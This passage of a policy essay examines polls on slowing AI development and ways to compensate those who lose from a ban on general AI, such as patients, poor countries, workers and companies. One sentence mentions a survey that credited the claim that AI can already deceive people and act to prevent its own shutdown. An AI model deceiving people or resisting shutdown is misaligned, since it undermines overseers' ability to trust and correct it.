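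Polls disagree about which age group is more worried about the speed of AI development. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports on an Associated Press-NORC poll from late September in which people under 30 were more likely than those over 60 to call it too fast. But in a YouGov (2026) poll conducted between 29 May and 1 June, 28 per cent of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18 per cent of older adults.

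| What people agreed with or chose | Survey of Americans | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 76% (18–34) | 91% (65 and over) |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, rather than no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 64% (18–34) | 74% (65 and over) |
| The same ban, rather than compulsory safeguards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 24% (18–34) | 21% (65 and over) |
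| Companies should "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time" | Axios Harris, May 2025 | 74% (Generation Z) | 91% (baby boomers) |
| AI is developing "too fast" | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 70% (under 30) | 60% (60 and over) |
| AI will have a negative effect on society over 20 years | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 48% (18–29) | 37% (50 and over) |

The young may dislike AI mainly because of work. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent in a year. Older people may be more willing to support safety rules of any kind. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74 per cent of the oldest group supported a formal safety review for advanced models, compared with 44 per cent of the youngest.

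These results don't quite contradict Bostrom, because "65 and over" includes people with very different prospects. In the earlier example, a one-year wait for safer AI began to hurt most people in rich countries only once they reached their seventies, so many 65-year-olds would gain from it. Hospice patients might answer differently, but online surveys of voters probably reach very few of them.

### The sick and the poor

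Neither the AI Policy Institute nor Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which also asks directly about restrictions, breaks down its results by health. Age is a poor substitute for health data, since a forty-year-old with motor neurone disease has more reason to want fast progress than most pensioners do.

It is also unclear whether any major patients' organisation has taken a position on limiting general AI. An organisation could want strict privacy rules for software that reads scans and have no view on superintelligence. The man with lung cancer who asked Congresswoman Ansari to reconsider her ban was speaking for himself. Even a formal statement might not represent most patients, since they may disagree with each other, as the AIDS activists did over faster drug approval.

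There is a little evidence about income within the United States. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and asked about several ways of developing advanced AI. An immediate pause until someone proves the technology safe was the second most popular approach in households with incomes below $50,000, but was not in the top three in either of the higher income groups. These are rankings, so the difference in support could be small, but they don't suggest that poorer Americans want advanced AI sooner than richer Americans do.

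The pattern between countries looks closer to what would be expected from Bostrom's argument. In April and May 2024, Ipsos asked nearly 24,000 people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, 83 per cent agreed in China, 80 in Indonesia and 77 in Thailand, compared with 40 per cent in Canada, 39 in the United States and 36 in the Netherlands.

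Ipsos interviewed people online, however, so it missed those without internet access, and in many developing countries its samples are more urban, educated and prosperous than the population. Income also explains only part of the difference. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in early 2025, about half of adults in Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI, much as in Italy and the United States. Only 16 per cent felt that way in South Korea, which is far richer than Brazil.

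Neither international survey asked those people about a ban. A shopkeeper in Jakarta might like her chatbot and still want governments to ban superintelligence, and under version (a) she could have both. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of mostly North American and European surveys, cautions against applying its findings elsewhere.

### Do people change their minds when a survey mentions cures?

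Bryson Gillette did ask people about medical benefits. It described "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled people at a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed them at almost all tasks. It then asked whether various benefits were good reasons to develop each kind and whether various risks were good reasons not to. Eighty-three per cent thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

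Support for waiting was still high. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 per cent said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute was already campaigning for restrictions, but the questionnaire gave respondents reasons on both sides.

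People were less enthusiastic about the benefit that matters most in Bostrom's model. Only 58 per cent called "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 22 per cent called it a bad one. By comparison, 67 per cent called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason. Some respondents may have doubted that AI could end death, and others may not have wanted it to. Either group would have less reason to hurry than a calculation based on 1,400 more years of life suggests.

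None of these questions told people that a delay could lead to deaths. Pollsters do sometimes mention a downside of regulation. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered American voters still preferred stricter rules when the question warned that the country might lose its lead in AI. Voters might react more strongly, though, to a warning that they could lose a parent to cancer.

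A researcher could test this by asking all respondents about a ten-year ban, but first telling half of them that it might delay a cure for Alzheimer's disease by several years. The difference between the two groups would show how much the possible delay affects support for the ban. Bryson Gillette showed all its respondents the benefits, so its results cannot show how many changed their minds because of them.

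These questions also did not offer specialist tools as an alternative to general AI. An older British survey by YouGov, published by late 2024, came fairly close to doing so. In that survey, 47 per cent of people were comfortable with AI less intelligent than the average person, 37 per cent with AI at human level and 26 per cent with anything above it. But it sorted systems by intelligence rather than by how many things they could do. It counted ChatGPT, a general system, among the less intelligent ones, while AlphaFold, a narrow system, is far better than any human at its one task.

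People may worry more about AI acting independently than about how many tasks it can do. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that Americans are much less comfortable when AI makes decisions about them than when they use it themselves. This discomfort resembles Aguirre's concern about autonomy, and it could apply as much to a narrow program that approves loans as to a general assistant. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI and wanted to slow its development but not stop it. That could equally mean keeping AI tools while delaying general AI, or developing all AI more slowly.

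### Why opinion can differ from self-interest

Bostrom warns that people's stated preferences may not match what is good for them according to his models. They may have different beliefs about the facts. A 75-year-old who expects superintelligence in 2060, or expects it to fail, would see little to gain from faster AI development. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026) reports that older adults are more unsure about what AI will do, and someone unsure whether a cure will come may prefer not to gamble on it.

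Love for grandchildren could also outweigh a large personal loss. Suppose a policy delays treatments, which shortens an 80-year-old woman's life expectancy by a year, but cuts the risk of an immediate catastrophe by two percentage points. On the earlier figures, the lower risk gives her back about two months, so she loses ten months overall. Each of her two ten-year-old grandsons gains about 17 months, ignoring any harm to them from slower medicine. If she values a year of a grandson's life even a third as much as a year of her own, she should support the policy. Young people's concern for their parents should make them less willing to accept delay, as Bostrom says, but these surveys show little sign that the young want to hurry.

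Some people also care about future generations. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 66 per cent of respondents called the possible extinction of humanity a good reason not to build superhuman AI. We can't tell from that answer whether they were thinking of future generations or of themselves, because extinction would kill them too.

People can also misjudge their own interests, for instance because they don't know what AI can do. Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of 16 abilities that AI might have. Of the high scorers, 72 per cent wanted superhuman AI held back or never built, compared with 49 per cent of the low scorers. Nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or older, so ignorance doesn't obviously explain older people's caution. But the test is a flawed measure of knowledge, because respondents got credit for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown,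 and anyone who believes that has a reason to be cautious.

Social pressure could lead some people to hide their impatience. A sick man may be ashamed to say that he would accept a danger to everyone for a chance at his own cure. Bostrom mentions this possibility, although the pressure is probably weaker in an online survey than in an interview.

Distrust may matter more than embarrassment. People who expect the benefits of AI to go to others will think they lose little if those benefits are delayed. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 63 per cent thought a massive concentration of wealth and power was a good reason not to develop expert-level AI. Gallup found that only 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. But distrust of government can also weaken support for restrictions, because people might doubt that a ban would make them safer. According to the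 University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*, 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

### Can a poll show consent?

The Statement on Superintelligence and Häggström both make public support a condition for building superintelligence, so someone would have to measure public opinion. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for the same temporary ban was 42 percentage points lower when the question offered safeguards as the alternative, so whoever chose the question could largely decide the result. American polls also leave out about 96 per cent of the people who would share the risk.

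A majority can favour an unfair policy, especially if most of its members are healthy and the policy harms only a few sick people. Support from the people who stand to lose would be stronger evidence that the policy is fair, if they still gave it after being told what they might lose. A dying woman who prefers to wait for a treatment for her grandchildren's sake has much less to complain about than one who wanted it sooner and was outvoted. But she can accept the delay only for herself, not for another patient who wants the treatment.

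## How could the losers be compensated?

A patient who would otherwise refuse to wait for a treatment might agree if she got something in return, such as better care now or an early place in a drug trial. If limiting AI to narrow systems makes other people much safer, they could pay for this compensation and still be better off.

### Why passing the test pays nobody

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for changes that help some people and hurt others. Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, a change is an improvement if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) wanted to avoid adding up different people's satisfactions, which he compared to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. The test instead uses what each person would pay or accept.

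Suppose a narrow-only policy lowers the chance of survival by five percentage points for a million American patients, and lowers the risk of catastrophe by one point for all 340 million Americans. If a life is valued at $10 million, the patients lose $500,000 each, or $500 billion in total. The added safety is worth $100,000 to each American, or $34 trillion in total. The gains could easily compensate the patients, because about $1,500 from each American would cover their loss.

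It passes Kaldor's test even if nobody pays the $1,500. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper but cost landowners money. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, he said whether the landowners should receive anything was "a political question". A government could likewise cite the $34 trillion to justify the policy and give the patients nothing.

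In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change can pass the test and that reversing it can then pass too. In other cases, neither passes. Suppose a dying woman and a healthy man have $50,000 each. If general AI is legal, he has to buy her consent to a ban, and she may want more than he owns. If a ban is already in force, she has to buy his consent to lift it, and he may want more than she owns. If both do, neither change passes the test, and whichever rule came first stays in place.

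For the same reason, $500,000 may be far too little for a patient who thinks general AI is her only hope.

### Paying patients before it is too late

Money cannot compensate a patient who dies waiting for a treatment, though it could help her family. Compensation for patients therefore has to come early, and mostly as research, treatment and care.

Even research may come too late for people who are already ill. If a new programme takes ten years to produce a treatment, someone with a 10 per cent yearly risk of death has about a 65 per cent chance of dying first. The programme would mostly benefit people who fall ill later. Today's patients need help that can reach them within months, such as nursing at home, existing drugs that their insurers won't cover, or a place in a trial.

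Governments could pay for specialist medical AI out of taxes. Keep the Future Human suggests that America's Department of Energy, National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health should run such a programme together. Collecting data may be the best use of the money. AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a free archive that scientists had been filling since 1971, largely with public funding. Poorly understood diseases have no comparable archive, but starting to collect the data can be cheap. In Britain, a £3.2 million study called DecodeME analysed DNA from more than 15,000 people with chronic fatigue syndrome and reported in 2025 that eight regions of the genome were linked to the disease. But patients would gain nothing if a government funded an AI programme by cutting the same amount from its ordinary medical research.

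In an advance purchase commitment, a government or charity promises to buy a medicine at a set price if a company develops it. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. Companies received extra money for early doses and agreed to sell later ones to poor countries for no more than $3.50 each. Michael Kremer, who helped devise the idea, and two other economists estimated in 2020 that the vaccines had saved 700,000 lives. But suitable vaccines were already in late development when the scheme began, so the money mainly encouraged companies to build factories. A similar promise for Alzheimer's disease would cost taxpayers nothing if every company failed, but patients would be left without a new treatment.

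Faster clinical trials could help sooner. In March 2020, British researchers set up the RECOVERY trial, which tested several Covid-19 treatments at once in ordinary hospitals and collected only the most important data. Within about three months, it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Governments could fund permanent trials of this kind for other diseases. They would save less time on diseases that progress slowly, because RECOVERY needed to follow patients for only 28 days, while an Alzheimer's trial has to run for years.

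Wider access to experimental drugs could be the fastest way to help patients. America's right-to-try law achieved little, partly because companies did not have to supply the drugs. France pays companies for some promising medicines before full approval, which gives them a reason to take part. In 2021 the United States authorised $100 million a year for research on motor neurone disease and similar illnesses, including grants to supply experimental drugs to patients who could not join trials.

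Early access to an unproven drug gives patients only a chance of benefit, because the drug may not work. The FDA approved Relyvrio for motor neurone disease in 2022 based on a trial with 137 patients. A trial of 664 patients then found no benefit, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2024. If a government offered such drugs as compensation for a delay, many patients would receive nothing of value.

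### Two treaties that promised help to poor countries

When governments agreed to phase down CFCs, India and China had little reason to join the treaty. They had caused little of the damage to the ozone layer and wanted cheap refrigerators. In 1990 rich countries agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. If a factory in India needed new equipment to make refrigerators without CFCs, the fund could pay for it. India and China joined soon afterwards.

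The fund has since approved more than $4 billion, and developing countries hold half the seats on its governing committee. They also had ten more years than rich countries to give up CFCs, and production for most uses ended worldwide in 2010. Enforcement was imperfect. Scientists later traced new emissions of one CFC partly to eastern China, but these fell after the discovery became public.

A similar fund for AI would have trouble working out how much to pay, because there is no invoice for the growth or cures that general AI might have brought, as there is for a refrigerator factory's new equipment. The fund could more easily pay for specific replacements, such as crop forecasts, tuberculosis screening and the computing power to run them.

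The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has a less encouraging record. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return all members promised the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty set no amount of money or deadline. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has provided some useful help, such as using radiation to sterilise tsetse flies and wipe them out on Zanzibar's main island. But it depends on voluntary contributions for much of this work. When the agency launched a cancer programme in 2022, more than 20 African countries still had no radiotherapy.

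The countries that sell nuclear equipment also restricted exports after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 2008 they made an exception for India, which had never signed the treaty. Countries that had kept their promise could reasonably ask what they had gained by it.

Several recent proposals for AI agreements include a similar bargain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends sharing AI resources and technologies to attract states that are not at the forefront of development. It adds that leading states might agree because sharing could win them new customers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that existing AI will keep producing benefits even if development stops, so an agreement to stop could include a promise to share those benefits. But it doesn't specify how they would be shared or what a country could do if the promise were broken.

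Another proposal would use chips as the reward. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes letting states import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their AI regulation. This is easier to enforce than a vague promise of technology, because sellers can stop shipments. But it could hurt countries too poor to run a regulator that meets the standard. They would need money for officials and inspectors before they could get any chips.

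In all these proposals, sharing is mainly a way to get governments to sign. A government could accept computing power and use it for its own ministries or army, while the farmer without internet access received nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who think everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology, mention free services as one way to deliver that benefit. A fund could pay for such services directly, for example by covering the cost of calls to a farming advice line.

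### Workers and regions

A ban on general AI would eliminate jobs at AI companies, chip makers and data-centre construction sites. It would also reduce tax revenue in places such as Loudoun County, Virginia, which relies heavily on taxes from data centres.

Since 1962 the United States has offered trade adjustment assistance to workers who lose their jobs because of imports. Taxpayers fund retraining and extra months of unemployment benefit. An evaluation for the Labor Department in 2012 found that participants still earned less than similar workers four years after losing their jobs. But people who choose retraining may have worse prospects to begin with. The economist Benjamin Hyman addressed this problem by comparing workers whose applications happened to go to lenient officials with those whose applications went to strict ones. He found that workers who received help earned about $50,000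 more over ten years, although the advantage faded with time.

The programme also offered older workers wage insurance, which paid half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one, up to $10,000 over two years. An electrician who left a $60,000 job building data centres for one paying $45,000 would receive $7,500 a year and reach the limit after 16 months. Hyman and two colleagues found that the insurance helped people return to work sooner, and that extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits covered its cost. Congress still let the whole programme lapse for new applicants in 2022.

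Applicants had to show that trade had contributed to their job losses. Under a narrow-only policy, an electrician might be able to show that a company had cancelled a data centre because of the ban, but a graduate could not prove that an AI company would have hired her without it. Keep the Future Human proposes a basic income, which requires no such proof and would also reach workers replaced by specialist tools. It suggests governments could tax AI companies, invest part of the money in the companies' shares and pay dividends to the public. But a policy that reduced the companies' profits would also reduce the dividends.

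Germany went further in its coal exit. A law passed in 2020 requires it to stop burning coal for power by 2038, and the government promised:

- up to €40 billion for the coal regions
- €4.35 billion for RWE and LEAG, the main companies that mine and burn lignite (brown coal)
- up to about €5 billion to support older coal workers until they reach pension age.

About 20,000 people work in lignite, so the regional money alone comes to about €2 million per job. But most of it goes to railways, research institutes and public buildings rather than directly to the miners. One visible success is a railway repair works in Cottbus, which opened in 2024 with plans for 1,200 jobs. Early evaluations could not yet show an effect on employment across the regions, and critics complained that some of the money went to local amenities that would create few jobs.

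Germany also had 18 years to prepare, and it knew where the mines were and who worked in them. A freeze on general AI could begin within months, and many of the people who lost out would be programmers and investors scattered around the world.

### Do AI companies have to be paid?

American law would probably not require much compensation for a ban. The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Since 1922, the Supreme Court has accepted that a regulation can be a taking if it goes too far. Judges usually weigh how much the owner loses, whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations the owner relied on when investing, and the nature of the government's action.

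These tests often favour the government when it bans something dangerous. In 1887 the Court refused compensation to Peter Mugler, a Kansas brewer whose brewery lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol. In 1992 it ruled that a landowner must usually be paid if a regulation removes all of his land's economic value, but added that owners of other kinds of property should be aware that a new rule might make their property worthless.

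A company would have a weak claim under version (a), because nobody yet owns a superintelligence. Its claim would be stronger under version (c), which would ban products that already earn money, although its chips could still run specialist tools. If officials seized the chips, the government would almost certainly have to pay for them.

Governments sometimes pay more than their own courts would require. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay energy companies about €2.4 billion to settle claims over its decision to close nuclear power stations early. One of the companies, Sweden's Vattenfall, had also sued under an international investment treaty.

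Payment may still be the cheapest way to overcome opposition. American tobacco farming shows how a buyout works. From the 1930s, the government supported tobacco prices by limiting production, and only people with a quota could grow the crop for the supported market. Congress ended the system in 2004 and promised quota owners and growers about $10 billion over ten years. Owners received $7 per pound of quota and growers $3, so a farmer who owned and used a quota of 10,000 pounds got $100,000. Cigarette makers and importers funded the payments in proportion to their market shares.

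The number of tobacco farms fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to 16,000 in 2007. But the tobacco buyout did not ban the crop, and farmers could keep growing it without a quota. An AI company would lose more if it had to give up its main product. The government would also need someone other than AI companies to pay for the compensation, since companies that funded their own would be no better off as a group.

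Phasing in the limits costs taxpayers less, because companies have time to recover what they have spent. But advance notice could make the danger worse if companies rushed to train larger models before the deadline. Some landowners in North Carolina reacted this way to protection for the red-cockaded woodpecker, cutting down their trees early, before the birds could move in and make logging illegal.

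### Sending the bill to the future

Many of the people who would benefit from a lower risk of extinction are children or not yet born, so they cannot directly compensate the people who lose out today. John Broome, a philosopher and economist at Oxford, argues that climate policy can get around this problem.

In *A World Climate Bank*, Broome and Foley (2016) imagine two islands. Factories on Windward Island send smog to Leeward Island, and the wind is too strong for the Leeward Islanders to send anything back. The Windward Islanders can still cut the smog without making a sacrifice if they already float gifts downwind regularly. They can keep enough of the gifts to be no worse off, and the Leeward Islanders may gladly accept fewer gifts in exchange for cleaner air.

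People today leave later generations roads, buildings and machines, along with pollution. Broome and Foley say that people today could spend less on roads, buildings and machines and more on wind farms and insulation, without consuming less themselves. Governments would issue very long-term bonds to pay for the change and to compensate anyone who loses by it. Broome and Foley believe that the present generation has a duty to cut emissions and no right to be paid for it, but they recommend paying anyway because decades of negotiations suggest that governments will not accept a sacrifice.

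A narrow-only policy could use the same method. Suppose a state with 100 million taxpayers borrows $100 billion for medical research and care, to make up for delayed cures. It spends $10 billion a year for ten years, paying the interest as it goes, then repays the debt over the following 30 years at 2 per cent interest above inflation. The repayments cost each taxpayer about $45 a year, or $1,340 in total.

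| Group | What they give up | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients during the ten years | A chance of an earlier cure from general AI | Research, trials and care |
| Savers who buy the bonds | Other uses for their money | Interest and repayment |
| Taxpayers in the next 30 years | $45 a year | A lower risk of catastrophe |
| People who would have used the buildings and machines that savers no longer fund | Some of those buildings and machines | The same lower risk |

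A boy who is ten when the state starts borrowing might pay the whole $1,340 as an adult. On Jones's figures, cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points would be worth $2,000 to him, so he would gain if the policy did that. If a million patients had each lost one expected year of life, the research and care would have to give them a million extra years in total to make up for it. That would cost $100,000 per year of life, which American health economists often regard as acceptable value.

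The borrowed money would come from people alive now. As Broome and Foley point out, later governments repay later bondholders, so the debt is not a burden on their generation as a whole. Later people are worse off because they inherit fewer buildings and machines. To research today's diseases, the state also has to hire scientists who are already trained, and at first there may not be enough of them.

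Maltais (2015), in *Making Our Children Pay for Mitigation*, doubts that such payments can fully compensate people today. He imagines a smoker in a room full of asthmatics. If the smoker quit, they would gain far more than he lost, but their gain would be fewer asthma attacks, which they could not transfer to him. If they owned little else that he wanted, they could not compensate him. People spared from an AI catastrophe would have the same problem, because they could offer a dying patient money but not any of the years they had gained.

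Maltais also says that most investment in roads and buildings serves people alive now and benefits later generations only as a by-product, so cutting it would be a loss to the present generation. Lawlor (2016) adds in *The Absurdity of Economists’ Sacrifice-free Solutions to Climate Change* that people usually demand more to give something up than they would have paid to get it. Someone who has just bought a house for £350,000 will probably want more than that if the council decides to demolish it. He also notes that governments can borrow only so much, and that money borrowed for the climate cannot pay for medical research or schools.

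These criticisms show that economic theory alone cannot guarantee that a policy will require no sacrifice. They are weaker objections to borrowing to soften the loss. Maltais himself thinks borrowing from the future would be much better than doing nothing about the climate. Lawlor's point about medical research is also weaker here, since the state would be borrowing to pay for it.

Broome (2018), in *Efficiency and Future Generations*, weakens his earlier claim. He accepts that a large policy affects who is born, so nobody can say that each future person would be better off under it. His looser standard requires that people alive now prefer the change and that future people, taken together, receive resources at least as valuable as before. He admits that this makes the argument less important in practice. He also leaves out uncertainty, whereas the benefit of a narrow-only policy is entirely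 probabilistic. In most of the possible futures that people worry about, humanity would have survived anyway, and taxpayers would be repaying a debt for unnecessary protection.

The problem of identity doesn't apply to the ten-year-old boy or the billions of other people who would be safer, because they are already alive. On Jones's figures, they gain enough to pay most of the compensation themselves. A government could also raise part of it from AI companies. Under version (b), companies with existing assistants could keep selling them without facing a better rival, so the state could charge for the licences. It would raise less if many companies offered equally good assistants, because competition would keep profits low.

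### Would anyone believe the promise?

Poor countries have good reason to doubt promises of aid. In 2009 rich countries promised them $100 billion a year for climate projects by 2020, but did not reach that level until 2022. COVAX, a scheme to share Covid-19 vaccines fairly, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered fewer than half.

A promise is more believable if donors pay in advance or lose something when they break it. Broome and Foley would give their climate bank a fixed share of tax revenue, and would let countries belong to the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund only if they belonged to the bank. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a design in which member states hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any of them can stop development by withholding its key. If poor countries held some of the keys,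 they could withhold them until the promised tools arrived, but a single government could also use its key to extract much more than it had been promised.

Patients need to know that the wait will end. The same paper says that most proposals for limiting AI plan for an eventual end because broad limits give up benefits. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their limits once researchers have been solving safety problems successfully for several years, experts agree that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. They would also want a cautious, globally monitored project to develop the AI. These conditions are sensible, but a patient cannot tell from them whether she will wait eight years or forty.

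Payments can also encourage false or inflated claims. Under the Kyoto climate treaty, factories in developing countries earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms when they make a refrigerant. The researcher Michael Wara estimated in 2007 that the credits would cost buyers about €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Some factories appeared to make more refrigerant so they would have more gas to destroy. The think tank Ember calculated that Germany's payment to the lignite companies was nearly €2 billion too high. AI companies could exaggerate even more easily, because nobody knows what a product they never built would have earned.

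Broome and Foley would pay the owners of coal and oil only what their reserves are really worth. Share prices can overstate this value, because burning all the known reserves would wreck the economy that is supposed to buy them. The same applies to shares in AI companies if their price depends on launching systems that might kill the customers. If a launch added one percentage point to the risk of extinction, the harm to Americans alone would be $34 trillion on Jones's figures, more than any company is worth. If a company had to pay for that risk, its shareholders might have no lost profits to be compensated for.

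Some people will find any payment to these companies offensive. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it paid £20 million to slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. The payment helped the law pass, but it rewarded the wrong people. Broome and Foley point out that if someone harms you every day and you pay him to stop, you may both be better off, but he has still treated you unjustly.

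Buying out AI companies could also encourage new ones to start dangerous projects in the hope of a payment. A government can limit this by paying only for investments made before a fixed date in the past. Congress did something similar when it bought out tobacco farmers in 2004 and based the payments on 2002 quotas.
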